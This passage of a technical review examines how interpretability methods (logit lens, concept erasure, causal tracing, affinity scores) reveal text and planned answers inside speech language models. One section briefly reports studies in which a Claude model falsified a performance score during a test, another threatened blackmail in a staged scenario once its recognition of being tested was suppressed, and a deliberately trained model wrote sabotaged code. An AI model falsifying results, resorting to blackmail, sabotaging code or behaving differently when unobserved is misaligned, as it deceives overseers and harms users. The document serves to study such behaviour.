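Ultravox's training makes this agreement less surprising. According to Fixie AI's *Model Card for Ultravox*, the developers froze the language model and trained the rest to match the output scores of the text-based backbone. A model trained to answer speech as Llama answers writing should agree with a Llama cascade, whatever its hidden states contain. Ultravox's speech encoder also comes from a version of Whisper, which may explain the shared "Amante". The high kappa is therefore better evidence about Ultravox's answers than about the text in its hidden states.

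The cascade for Qwen2-Audio may not be a true match. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) name the older Qwen-7B, not Qwen2-7B, as the model's backbone. According to *Qwen-Audio* (2023), Qwen-7B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which fits the states Billa examined. A mismatch could explain why Qwen2-Audio's kappa on SST-2 fell from 0.62 to 0.54 with the supposedly matched cascade. Billa also attributes some of the model's behaviour to a cross-attention encoder, but Chu and colleagues describe only an encoder, a pooling layer and a language model. The comparison needs repeating with Qwen-7B before anyone concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes speech differently from a cascade.

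### How much text is present?

Billa looked for text inside the two models by applying the logit lens to 1,000 utterances and measuring precision, the share of decoded tokens that appear anywhere in the transcript.

| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| 28 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 |

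Even at Ultravox's best layer, about two thirds of the decoded tokens are not in the transcript. These figures can't be compared directly with the recall rates for implicit transcription in interleaved models, because Billa took only the top token at each position and scored one layer at a time.

One reading from Ultravox was "the House of Commons in July", but the transcript had "House of Commons on April 27th 1992". Nobody had said "July", but it plausibly follows "in". Layer 31 is at or next to the top of the network, where hidden states are about to become predictions of the next token. The decoded text therefore probably mixes words the model received with guesses about what would come next.

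The difference between the two models is harder to interpret because Billa decoded only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio. Any positions that hold the written prompt would tend to lower Qwen2-Audio's precision.

A trained probe also ranked the models in the opposite order. It predicted characters position by position and recovered 50% of them from Qwen2-Audio at layer 0 and 29% at layer 31. From Ultravox, it recovered 3% at layer 0 and 20% at layer 31. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio's encoder delivers text-like states to the backbone, while Ultravox's backbone builds them layer by layer. That may be right, but this type of probe can output at most one character per position, so it will do badly wherever a position covers several letters' worth of sound. Qwen2-Audio mostly avoids this problem because its positions are only 40 milliseconds long.

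### Is the decoded text enough to answer from?

To test whether the decoded text is sufficient to produce Ultravox's answers, Billa gave the text that the logit lens produced at Ultravox's layer 31 to a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same prompt but no audio. If the second copy gives the same answers as Ultravox, the text is sufficient. The table also shows how well the ordinary cascade, which uses Whisper's transcript, agreed with Ultravox on the same tasks.

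| Task | Kappa with Ultravox, decoded text | Kappa with Ultravox, Whisper transcript | Accuracy, decoded text | Accuracy, Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.943 | 0.933 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.141 | 0.737 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 0.253 | 0.800 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion (MELD) | 0.154 | 0.556 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

The decoded text worked as well as Whisper's transcript for identifying news topics, although most of the decoded tokens were wrong. A few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify the topic, even if they are out of order and the words between them are missing.

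Sentiment often depends on a small word. "A bad film" and "not a bad film" share their keywords, and a noisy decoding can easily lose the "not". Given the decoded text, the second copy judged sentiment correctly about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Commonsense questions depend on how the words relate to one another, and the second copy answered 33.1% of them correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. The restaurant assistant would face the same difficulty, because "table" and "tonight" are enough to recognise a booking request, but the reply also needs the hour, which may be a single token.

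Billa treats the emotion task as a negative control because no text contains the tone of voice. But Whisper's transcript doesn't contain the tone either, and the cascade that used it reached 0.556. The drop from 0.556 to 0.154 must come from the quality of the decoded text.

The low scores also don't show that Ultravox lacks an adequate transcript. It answered 84.2% of the sentiment questions correctly, so its hidden states must have held information that the logit lens missed. The high score on news topics doesn't prove that Ultravox relies on the decoded keywords either, because some of them might be by-products of recognising the topic. For example, if "sports" appeared in the text decoded from a story about a match, though nobody had said the word, it would help the second copy choose the right answer. Billa argues that layer 31 does not simply encode the final answer, because kappa would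 then be close to 1 on every task. This rules out the answer leaking into the decoded text on every task, but topic words could still appear there on a task that asks for the topic.

### Erasing the text

The test of necessity removes information from the hidden states and measures how much the answers suffer. Billa used the method from *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the smallest change to a set of vectors that stops any linear classifier from predicting a chosen label better than a constant guess would. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

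$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}\,(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $\Sigma$ describes how the states vary around it. The formula first subtracts the average and rescales the result so that all directions vary equally. The matrix $P$ then keeps only the directions linked to the label. After undoing the rescaling, the method subtracts this part from the original state.

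Suppose a toy model stores "nine" as (3, 6) and "five" as (3, 4), so the average is (3, 5). Only the second number distinguishes the words. Erasure changes both to (3, 5), so they can no longer be told apart, but the result is still a typical hidden state for this model.

Billa left out the average because it came from audio positions, and applying it to the words that the model generates made the output collapse. In the toy model, leaving out the average turns both words into (3, 0). This also removes the difference between them, but it produces a state that later layers have never received. In a real model, the damage would depend on how much of the average lies along the erased directions.

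The eraser Billa calls text erasure used first-word labels and removed 159 directions. Another targeted the sequence of characters, and a third targeted the number of times each character occurs. As controls, Billa erased pitch and energy (roughly loudness), and a random set of 159 directions. Billa applied each eraser at nine layers at once and on every pass through the network, including those that generate the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, with Ultravox first and Qwen2-Audio second. The last row is the expected score for random guessing.

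| Erased information | News topics | Sentiment (SST-2) | Commonsense | Emotion (MELD) | Sarcasm (MUStARD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9 / 80.6 | 86.1 / 83.0 | 70.4 / 63.6 | 40.8 / 43.5 | 57.2 / 52.8 |
| Text (first word) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Character sequence | 9.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.0 | 32.5 / 4.1 |
| Character counts | 5.9 / 20.1 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 19.6 / 6.5 | 3.1 / 4.1 | 34.5 / 15.5 |
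| Pitch and energy | 70.0 / 75.1 | 70.4 / 79.1 | 50.8 / 57.1 | 37.7 / 25.5 | 53.2 / 50.0 |
| Random directions | 78.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 51.0 | 18.9 / 19.1 | 51.2 / 50.0 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 50 | 20 | 14 | 50 |

Billa concludes that both models depend on their internal text, because erasing it destroys their accuracy and random erasure does far less harm. But losing the transcript alone would not lower accuracy this much, since a model could still answer "positive" or "negative" and be right about half the time. To score zero on a two-way task, a model must either choose the wrong answer every time, which requires information about the right one, or fail to give a valid answer.

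The second explanation is much more likely. The backbone uses many of the same directions to read words and to write them, and the erasers also altered the states from which the model generates its answer. A model without those directions may write gibberish even if it has processed the recording correctly. This is an inference from the scores, and counting the invalid answers would test it.

Ultravox's results after the character sequence was erased support the same conclusion. Its accuracy on news topics fell to 9.0%, well below chance, but it still answered 44.9% of the commonsense questions correctly. If the eraser had mainly damaged the transcript, one would expect accuracy to fall less on news topics than on commonsense questions, because the sufficiency test showed that a few keywords are enough to identify a topic.

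The random control is evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Ultravox still had 84.6% accuracy on sentiment after losing 159 random directions at nine layers, so removing that many directions does not by itself break the output, and something about the text directions matters. But random directions make a weak comparison. In a space of about 4,096 dimensions, removing them takes away on average only 4% of a state's squared length, while the text eraser targets directions along which the states vary with the label. The random control also lowered accuracy on other tasks. Ultravox lost 11.8 percentage points on commonsense questions and 21.9 on emotion, and Qwen2-Audio lost 24.4 points on emotion.

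The experiment therefore shows that the models need the erased directions to complete the task, but not whether they need them to understand the speech or to write the answer. Giving the altered model the same questions in writing would help distinguish these. If it failed on those too, the erasure would have damaged more than an internal transcript of speech. Researchers could also erase the directions only at audio positions, or restore information instead of deleting it, as *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) does by copying hidden states from a run with the real audio into a run with silence.

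### Sound that is kept but little used

Billa also trained linear probes to predict energy and pitch from the hidden states, and scored them by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. From layer 0 to layer 31, the score for energy fell only from 0.92 to 0.86 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.86 to 0.83 in Ultravox. Pitch was harder to decode, even at layer 0, and its score fell from 0.63 to 0.48 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.37 to 0.31 in Ultravox.

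Erasing pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 points on sarcasm. Billa concludes that the model has acoustic information but doesn't use it. However, Ultravox scored only 57.2% on the two-way sarcasm task before the erasure, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Removing the same two directions did more harm on tasks where the answer depends on the words. Ultravox lost 15.7 points on sentiment and 19.6 on commonsense questions, more than when 159 random directions were removed. Billa suggests that the probes may have picked up artefacts of the synthetic voices used for those tasks. In Qwen2-Audio, the acoustic eraser removed text information as well as pitch and energy, lowering the share of characters that the probe could recover by up to 25 points at layer 8.

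Qwen2-Audio lost 18.0 points on emotion, which Billa takes as a sign that it partly uses the voice. But random erasure lowered its score even more, so the loss doesn't reliably support that conclusion.

The models' ordinary accuracy is better evidence that they neglect the voice. In the main evaluation, Ultravox scored 39.8% on emotion and Qwen2-Audio scored 43.6%, while a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5, which had no access to tone, scored 51.8%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only matched that cascade on emotion but beat it on sarcasm, by 68.1% to 60.0%, so it may have used the voice there.

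*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports a similar gap for speech that expresses pain. The acoustic cues became harder to decode after the early layers, and some reached the final layers without contributing to the answer. Writing the cues into the prompt as text made the models better at comparing two recordings of the same speaker, so they could reason about the cues when given them in words. The text did not help with single recordings, and adding the audio back often lowered accuracy.

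It may be hard to make an already trained model use cues from speaking style. Koduru and colleagues retrained only Qwen2-Audio's adapter, rewarding it for preserving speaking style and penalising it for preserving content. The model's descriptions of tone still depended almost entirely on the words, with a leakage ratio of 0.979, compared with 0.977 before retraining. The researchers think that style and content share directions that a linear adapter can't separate, which would also explain why erasing one so easily damages the other.

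Other models respond to the voice. To make their comparison fairer, Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences into seven groups to match the seven speaking styles. The leakage ratio was then 0.787 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.020 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Billa's description of speech models as "cascades in disguise" is therefore too broad.

### Natural speech and noise

Billa used synthetic voices for every task on which the transcript should be enough, and synthetic voices can distort a comparison with a cascade. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio and a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 the same questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. Some questions had no answer in the recording, and the prompt allowed the systems to say so.

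The cascade invented answers to 11.1% of the unanswerable questions with synthetic speech and 65.9% with human speech. Qwen2-Audio's rate hardly depended on the voice (78.6% with synthetic speech and 72.2% with human speech). The two systems therefore differed greatly with synthetic speech but were fairly similar with human speech. These results show that clean synthetic speech is a poor basis for conclusions about callers on a phone line. They don't show how Billa's kappa values would change, because Nesterenko and colleagues measured rates of invented answers rather than agreement on individual questions.

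Noise also affects speech models and cascades differently, though which it hurts more varies. When Billa mixed in other voices at the same volume as the speaker, the stronger Whisper cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the tasks where text should suffice, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions.

*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the opposite when comparing Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade that used an approximately matched language model. The speech model did better in every condition, and its lead in F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, grew to 0.112 in the worst noise. The studies used different languages, tasks and models, so neither result establishes how noise affects speech models in general.

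Examples from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) suggest how a speech model can outperform a cascade. Whisper transcribed the noisy command "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade then chose the wrong object and action. In such cases, a smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni could often recover the intended command from the sound. But it also replaced "rap" with "rock" in a request that the cascade got right. This second kind of error is more worrying for a request to book a table at nine, because the model could recognise the booking request and still get the hour wrong.

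These results don't rule out an internal transcript, since a speech model's own transcript may be better or worse than Whisper's. A companion study, *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026), raises a different doubt about whether models treat such a transcript as they treat written text. When audio and text contradicted each other, the models followed the text far more often than they favoured one of two conflicting texts, even when told to trust the audio. If they turned speech into something equivalent to written text, we would expect them to handle both kinds of conflict similarly.

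None of these later studies repeats the erasure test. Sternberg and colleagues provide indirect evidence from interleaved models. Across models that differed in size and training, those with more decodable spoken words also more often preferred a true spoken fact to a false one (a rank correlation of 0.70, p = 0.005). Better training could improve both, and Sternberg and colleagues did not test whether intervening on the transcription would change factual accuracy.

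## Can decoding show what the model is about to answer?

After the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", Sternberg and colleagues decoded "London", which nobody had said. The model may have been preparing an answer or just predicting the next word, since the answer and the next word are both "London" here.

### Words that nobody has said yet

To measure how often such readings occur, the researchers went back to their 282 synthesised prompts. At each spoken word they searched for the next word, and at the last word of the prompt they searched for the fact that completes the sentence. The table gives the logit lens's Recall@10 for both targets.

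| Starting point | Training data | Next word | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model (official SIMS) | Speech, text, one-third interleaved | 23.9% | 41.6% |
| Text model | Speech, text, one-third interleaved | 15.3% | 26.4% |
| Text model | Speech, text, two-thirds interleaved | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| Text model | Speech, text, five-sixths interleaved | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Text model | Speech and text, kept apart | 3.3% | 0.0% |
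| Random weights | Speech and text, kept apart | 6.7% | 4.8% |

Answers were easier to find than next words in the three models that did well, probably because each prompt has only one correct answer, while more than one next word can be reasonable. For example, either "Kingdom" or "States" could follow "United".

Scores of a few percent mean little, because common words appear in the candidate lists anyway. For the model with random weights, the lists even included the next word slightly more often than the word the model had just received.

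The results again depend on the decoding method. In the Qwen2.5 model, the logit lens found 6.5% of next words, the latent lens 35.0% and a linear probe 31.4%. The probe's score is the hardest to interpret because the probe could have learned from its own training data that "Kingdom" often follows "United". It would then output "Kingdom" whenever the hidden state identified "United", even if the model had not predicted a next word. The logit lens's score, though lower, is therefore better evidence that the model made a prediction.

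The target words appeared far more often than comparison words of similar frequency, but the comparison word for a target like "London" was not necessarily another capital. Showing that the model had retrieved the right fact would require comparing "London" with other capitals, such as "Paris" and "Rome", which a model might also rank highly after hearing "The capital of".

Across the prompts tested, the researchers found that the model did not consistently transcribe a word in earlier layers and predict the next one in later layers. They suggest that the two processes overlap. The layer at which "nine" is decoded therefore doesn't show whether the model transcribed the word or predicted it.

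### Do readable words go with better answers?

Factual accuracy was measured on pairs of spoken sentences, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and the same sentence with "red". A model passed if it gave the true version the higher probability. Transcription had a correlation of 0.70 with factual accuracy, and next-word recovery correlated with it almost as strongly (0.65, p = 0.012). Both correlations remain significant after correcting for two tests.

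The reported p-values correspond to about 14 models, many of them variants of one another. Some started from a text model and others from random weights, and this difference alone could produce much of the correlation. Training on text teaches a model facts about bananas and capitals, as well as the written vocabulary that makes spoken words readable, so both scores would rise even if the model never used the readable words to retrieve a fact. Sternberg and colleagues note that randomly initialised models had some readable words but little factual knowledge.

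A correlation across models also does not show what happens on a single question. Comparing one model's performance on prompts whose words are readable with its performance on other prompts would help. Showing cause would still require intervening on the transcription itself.

### Tracing a fact through SpiritLM

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, tests which hidden states an answer depends on. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied it to SpiritLM, the interleaved model built on Llama 2, in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*.

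The method takes three runs. In the clean run, the model receives "The capital of Italy is", and the researchers save its internal values and the probability of "Rome". In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors for "Italy", which makes "Rome" less likely. The third run has the same noise, but they restore one component $C$, such as the output of one layer at one position, to its value from the clean run. The indirect effect of that component is the probability it recovers:

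$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, clean } C}(\text{Rome}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Rome})$$

If "Rome" has a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 50% after a component is restored, the indirect effect is 40 percentage points. The restored component therefore passed on much of what the model needed to produce "Rome".

Modica and colleagues took almost 1,000 factual prompts from earlier work on text models, synthesised them as speech, and kept those that SpiritLM completed correctly. The model always answered in text. With written prompts, the strongest effects were at the subject ("Italy") in the early and middle layers and at the last position in the upper layers. Llama 2 showed nearly the same pattern. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject.

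Modica and colleagues conclude that the recall mechanism carries over only partly from text to speech, but they can't tell whether this is due to noise in the set-up or a poor mapping between speech and text tokens. Another possible explanation is that they restored one token position at a time. "Italy" may be a single text token, but at up to 25 speech tokens a second, the spoken name can fill a dozen positions. Restoring one of them leaves most of the name noisy, so the effect would be small even if the model recalled the fact in the same way as it does from text. The researchers grouped the effects by word afterwards, but restoring all of a word's positions at once would be a fairer comparison.

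SpiritLM answered these spoken prompts correctly, so a weak trace at one position does not show that the model lacks the fact, and a word decoded there may contribute very little to the answer.

### Similar states, worse answers

A spoken question can lead to a worse answer than the same question in writing, even when the two produce similar hidden states. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared written questions with synthesised readings of them in four models. On a set of 1,000 reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% correctly from text and 59.9% from speech. Most of the difference came from one type of yes-or-no question, which requires following a chain of statements about who is telling the truth. On these questions, the model scored 89.6% from text and 52.0% from speech, barely better than guessing.

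Unclear audio is not the main reason. Whisper transcribed a sample of the recordings with an average word error rate of 4.65%, and a cascade working from transcripts scored 67.4% on the full set.

To compare the hidden states, Hsu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle_F}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert HLH\rVert_F}, \qquad K = XX^\top,\quad L = YY^\top$$

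$X$ contains the speech states for one question and $Y$ the text states, with one row for each matched piece of the sentence. $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of speech states, $L$ does the same for text, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The score is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are the same apart from scale.

In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, CKA was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones. This held when the researchers compared individual speech states with individual text states instead of averaging over several. The evidence was weaker when they compared whole questions without matching their parts. In that comparison, only one of four combinations of model and benchmark met all their criteria.

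A high CKA also doesn't show whether speech and text use the same directions. In the toy model, swapping the two numbers in every state made the logit lens decode "white" as "why", but it would leave CKA at 1. Speech states can therefore have a high CKA with text states even when later layers can't use them well.

The researchers next looked at how strongly each layer favoured the correct answer. At the last position of the prompt they applied the logit lens to the candidate answers alone and calculated the margin

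$$m_\ell = q_\ell(y) - \max_{c \neq y} q_\ell(c)$$

where $q_\ell(c)$ is the probability of candidate $c$ at layer $\ell$ and $y$ is the correct answer. For the 233 problems that Qwen2.5-Omni solved only from text, the text margin was larger by 0.135 on average over the last six layers. For the 107 it solved only from speech, the speech margin was larger by 0.230.

Some difference is inevitable because the groups were chosen by which version led to the right answer. It is more informative that the curves separated mainly in the late layers, after the states had become similar. In a related test on general-knowledge questions, linear probes at layer 10 identified which of 34 school subjects a question belonged to about equally well from speech (71%) and text (70%). So a developer may decode the right topic from the middle layers even when the model goes on to answer wrongly. Similarly, Ultravox's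 decoded keywords were enough to classify news stories but not to answer commonsense questions.

What goes wrong in the late layers? One possibility is attention, since the position that produces the answer spreads its attention over more tokens when the question is spoken. Hsu and colleagues concentrated this attention without changing the input:

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}}$$

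Here $p_j$ is position $j$'s share of the attention to speech. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.6$, shares of 60% and 40% would become about 66% and 34%.

The edit widened the gap between the scores of the two possible answers by 0.008 to 0.033 in all four versions of the test when applied in layers 23 to 28, but had no consistent effect in the middle layers. A wider gap can favour the wrong answer, and the model often changed its answer when the researchers swapped the labels of the two options. The experiment therefore shows that late attention affects how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, but not whether it affects accuracy.

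Shortening the speech had larger effects. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected 113 of the 233 problems that the model had solved as text but not as speech, cutting out silences corrected 104, and merging similar audio positions inside the model corrected 99. But overall accuracy changed by only +2.2, +1.3 and −1.5 percentage points. A 2.2-point gain on 1,000 problems is a net gain of 22, so the faster recordings must also have turned at least 91 correct answers into wrong ones. Many of the model's answers to spoken problems seem to be so close to a tie that a small change in the input reverses them.

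Hsu and colleagues call this pattern "decision instability" and also found signs of it in MiniCPM-o. In Qwen2-Audio, speech and text states were never very similar, so its errors may arise earlier. In any of these models, an answer decoded from the middle layers could still be replaced by another before the model writes anything.

### When the decoded answer differs from the output

The correct answer can sometimes be decoded from a model's hidden states even when its output is wrong. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni 500 trivia questions as text and as speech, and it answered 87 of them correctly from text but wrongly from speech. For these 87 questions, the correct answer could be decoded from the middle layers in 83% of cases with text and 62% with speech. In some of the speech failures, the model may not have retrieved the fact.

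This sample contains only failures on spoken questions, so it can't show how often a decoded answer matches what the model goes on to say. A developer would need to know that rate for ordinary questions too before using decoded answers as an early warning.

One clip in the same study is about a president who was forced to resign. The model's transcript was garbled, but at the audio positions the logit lens ranked "water" and "gate" first at neighbouring positions, along with "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". Fan and colleagues present this as a hidden chain of reasoning that leads to the answer. However, the model computed these states before it received the question, so "Nixon" was either a word from the recording or something associated with it. The researchers acknowledge that a failed transcript does not prove the words were absent from the recording.

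Another clip, about the Kennedy assassination, asked for the city. "Assassination" was readable at the audio positions in the early and middle layers, but "Dallas" came to dominate only in the final layers, at the position where the answer begins.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the model commits to the audio content before the last fifth of its layers. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly with the audio and wrongly when the audio was blanked out, and copied hidden states at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without it. Copying them in the early layers restored the right answer for all ten clips, in the middle layers for nine, and in the last fifth for none.

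The result does show that the answer depends on the audio states, but not in the last layers. By then, the information has moved to the text positions, where copying middle-layer states also restored nine of the ten answers. The late appearance of "Dallas" suggests that the choice between answers could still be open there.

### Which internal content can a model put into words?

Experiments on text models have gone further, because researchers exchanged one readable word for another and watched the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a new method, the Jacobian lens. Where the logit lens leaves out all later layers, the Jacobian lens replaces them with an estimate of their average effect:

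$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right], \qquad p^{(\ell)}_{\text{Jacobian}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(J_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}_t\right)\right)$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the state at position $t$ would alter the final state at $t'$, which is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. A high-ranking word is therefore one that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, and not necessarily the predicted next token.

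In one test, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" was among the top words decoded from its hidden state. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the state unchanged, Claude answered "Rugby".

They also measured how much of a concept's representation such readings capture. They split each concept's representation into the part that a combination of 16 Jacobian lens directions could express and the remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it moved the new word into the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. In these tests, what the model could report depended mostly on the part the lens could read.

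The decoded word did not determine everything the model wrote. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a research summary, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's hidden states as it processed a Spanish passage. Asked to name the language, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the word "past" appeared among the readings only when the question asked about time, although the model continued the text in the correct tense either way. A model may therefore be using information that is missing from a decoded reading.

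Swapping words inside a model can also reveal intermediate steps. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" could be read partway through the network. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changed the answer from 8 to 6. A similar test of the "London" reading would replace "United Kingdom" with "France" inside the speech model and check whether the answer became "Paris".

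The original study covered text, code and images, but not audio. Fan and colleagues applied the idea to Qwen3-Omni and found readable words that depended on the sound in the same middle region of the network. But they used the logit lens, and their patches copied whole hidden states, which contain much more than the decoded word. They propose a larger study with a more faithful lens as a next step. Neither their experiments nor those on interleaved models show whether swapping a single decoded word would change how a model responds to speech.

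### Prediction, plan and intention

A decoded word that nobody has said yet may be a likely continuation, a candidate answer, a settled plan or part of an intention, and each interpretation needs different evidence.

When a caller has said "Can I have a table at", decoding the restaurant assistant's hidden states may yield "nine" simply because people often book tables for nine. To show that "nine" is a likely continuation, it is enough to show that the word can be decoded before the caller says it and that it ranks above comparable words, such as other hours.

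A decoded word is evidence of the model's coming answer only if it depends on the question. "London" might be readable after any sentence about the United Kingdom. Researchers could test this with "The currency of the United Kingdom is", where "pound" should replace "London". If "London" ranked just as highly there, it would reflect an association with the country and would not show that the model had identified the capital. Several candidates can also be present at once, so developers should look at other high-ranking words as well as the top one.

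If a model has settled on a word in advance, it must represent the word before saying it, and its output must depend on that representation. Anthropic reports that when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the rhyme word was readable at the start of the line, and replacing it with another word changed the whole line. There would be similar evidence for the restaurant assistant if "nine" were readable while it was still saying "Certainly, I have you down for a table at", and if replacing it with "eight" at that point made the sentence end in "eight". Generating the reply several times would also help. If the hour varied between attempts, the model had probably not settled on one.

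An intention is harder to establish than a plan, because the model must pursue a result in different ways as circumstances change. If researchers decode "five" before the assistant offers a table at five, they have shown at most a plan to say "five". To show an intention to fill the five o'clock slot, they would need evidence from across conversations. For instance, the assistant might keep steering callers towards five whether they asked for seven or nine, and stop when researchers removed the representation responsible.

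Anthropic is sometimes quicker to infer intent. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during a test, the word "manipulation" could be decoded as it wrote the numbers. Anthropic describes this as revealing the model's intentions, but the word could equally describe what the model was doing. An experiment with Sonnet 4.5 provides stronger evidence that decoded content can affect behaviour. In a staged scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, "fake" and "fictional" could be decoded and the model behaved well. After the researchers suppressed these and related words, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Recognising that the scenario was staged therefore affected the model's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't identify a goal that the model was pursuing.

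Decoded words matched a model's goal most clearly in a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to write sabotaged code. Even on ordinary programming requests, they could decode "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of its replies, and they found nothing similar in an unmodified model. The researchers could interpret these words with some confidence because they already knew how the model had learned to behave. A developer who decodes "five" from a misbehaving restaurant assistant doesn't have that knowledge to check the word against.

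## Can decoding show whether the model is listening or preparing to speak?

Suppose the restaurant assistant is reading out the evening's specials when the caller interrupts with "Nine, please, not five." A full-duplex model receives the caller's voice and its own at every timestep, so a word decoded at that moment may belong to either speaker. Chang and colleagues checked whose words the hidden states predicted and found that full-duplex models keep predicting their own speech for a while after a user interrupts. They then reduced this delay without retraining the models.

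The models tested were Moshi, PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat, which comes from the South Korean game company Krafton. According to the *Raon-Speech Technical Report* (2026), Raon-SpeechChat puts the user's speech, the assistant's text and the assistant's speech into a single sequence, whereas Moshi processes them in parallel.

### Whose words come next?

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 100 things a user might say, such as a complaint about a neighbour's barking puppy. Chang and colleagues turned them into speech, added ten seconds of silence for the speech model's reply, and applied the logit lens to every layer at every timestep.

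While the user spoke, PersonaPlex's middle layers often decoded to the user's next word. In the phrase "pros and cons", the readings at "pros" included "and", and those at "and" included "con" and "cons". In a question about tap water, the lens gave "water" at "tap". Other readings were plausible continuations but wrong. At "explain", the lens gave "why", "how" and "personal", but the user's next word was "their".

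Once PersonaPlex began to reply, the readings matched its own words, and did so across a wider range of layers. The match was weaker between words, when the model fills its text stream with padding while the audio catches up.

The final layers behave differently because they must produce an output at every timestep, even when only the user is speaking. While the model is silent, its text output is mostly padding, so a developer who decoded only the final layers during a caller's request might wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring the caller. Moshi also uses the same padding token for silence and for the gaps between its own words, so a single padding token does not show whether it is speaking. Raon-SpeechChat has a separate silence token, and its developers describe the model as being in a "listening" state while it outputs that token. But the token shows only that the model is silent,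 and a silent model could still miss what the caller says.

To predict "cons" after "pros and", the model must have recognised at least some of the preceding words, but it does not need to understand the question. Any language model that has seen the phrase often enough can complete it.

### Two affinity scores

To follow this behaviour over time, Chang and colleagues calculated two scores. Generation affinity measures how strongly a hidden state predicts the model's own output, and perception affinity measures how strongly it predicts the user's incoming speech. In simplified form, the scores at layer $\ell$ and timestep $t$ are

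$$S_{\text{gen}}^{(\ell)}(t) = p^{(\ell)}(m_t \mid t), \qquad S_{\text{perc}}^{(\ell)}(t) = p^{(\ell)}(u_{t+1} \mid t)$$

where $m_t$ is the token that the model is about to output, $u_{t+1}$ is the next token on the user's side, and $p^{(\ell)}$ is the probability obtained from the hidden state.

To classify a timestep, the researchers averaged each score over layers 12 to 24 and compared the average with a threshold. A timestep is generation-dominant if generation affinity reaches its threshold and perception affinity does not. It is perception-dominant if the reverse is true. Timesteps where both scores reach their thresholds, or both fall short, are in neither group.

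For PersonaPlex and Moshi, the thresholds correspond to probabilities of about 3% for generation and 2% for perception. These are low, but if all of Moshi's 32,000 text tokens were equally likely, each would have a probability of only about 0.003%. In a perception-dominant state, the user's next token is therefore much more likely than chance, though other tokens may well rank above it.

Perception affinity measures different things depending on which output head, or final projection, scores the user's side. The readings in the study's appendices, such as "cons", come from the text vocabulary, and no head is named there for the user's audio. In Moshi, an audio score would have to come from the smaller network that follows the main one.

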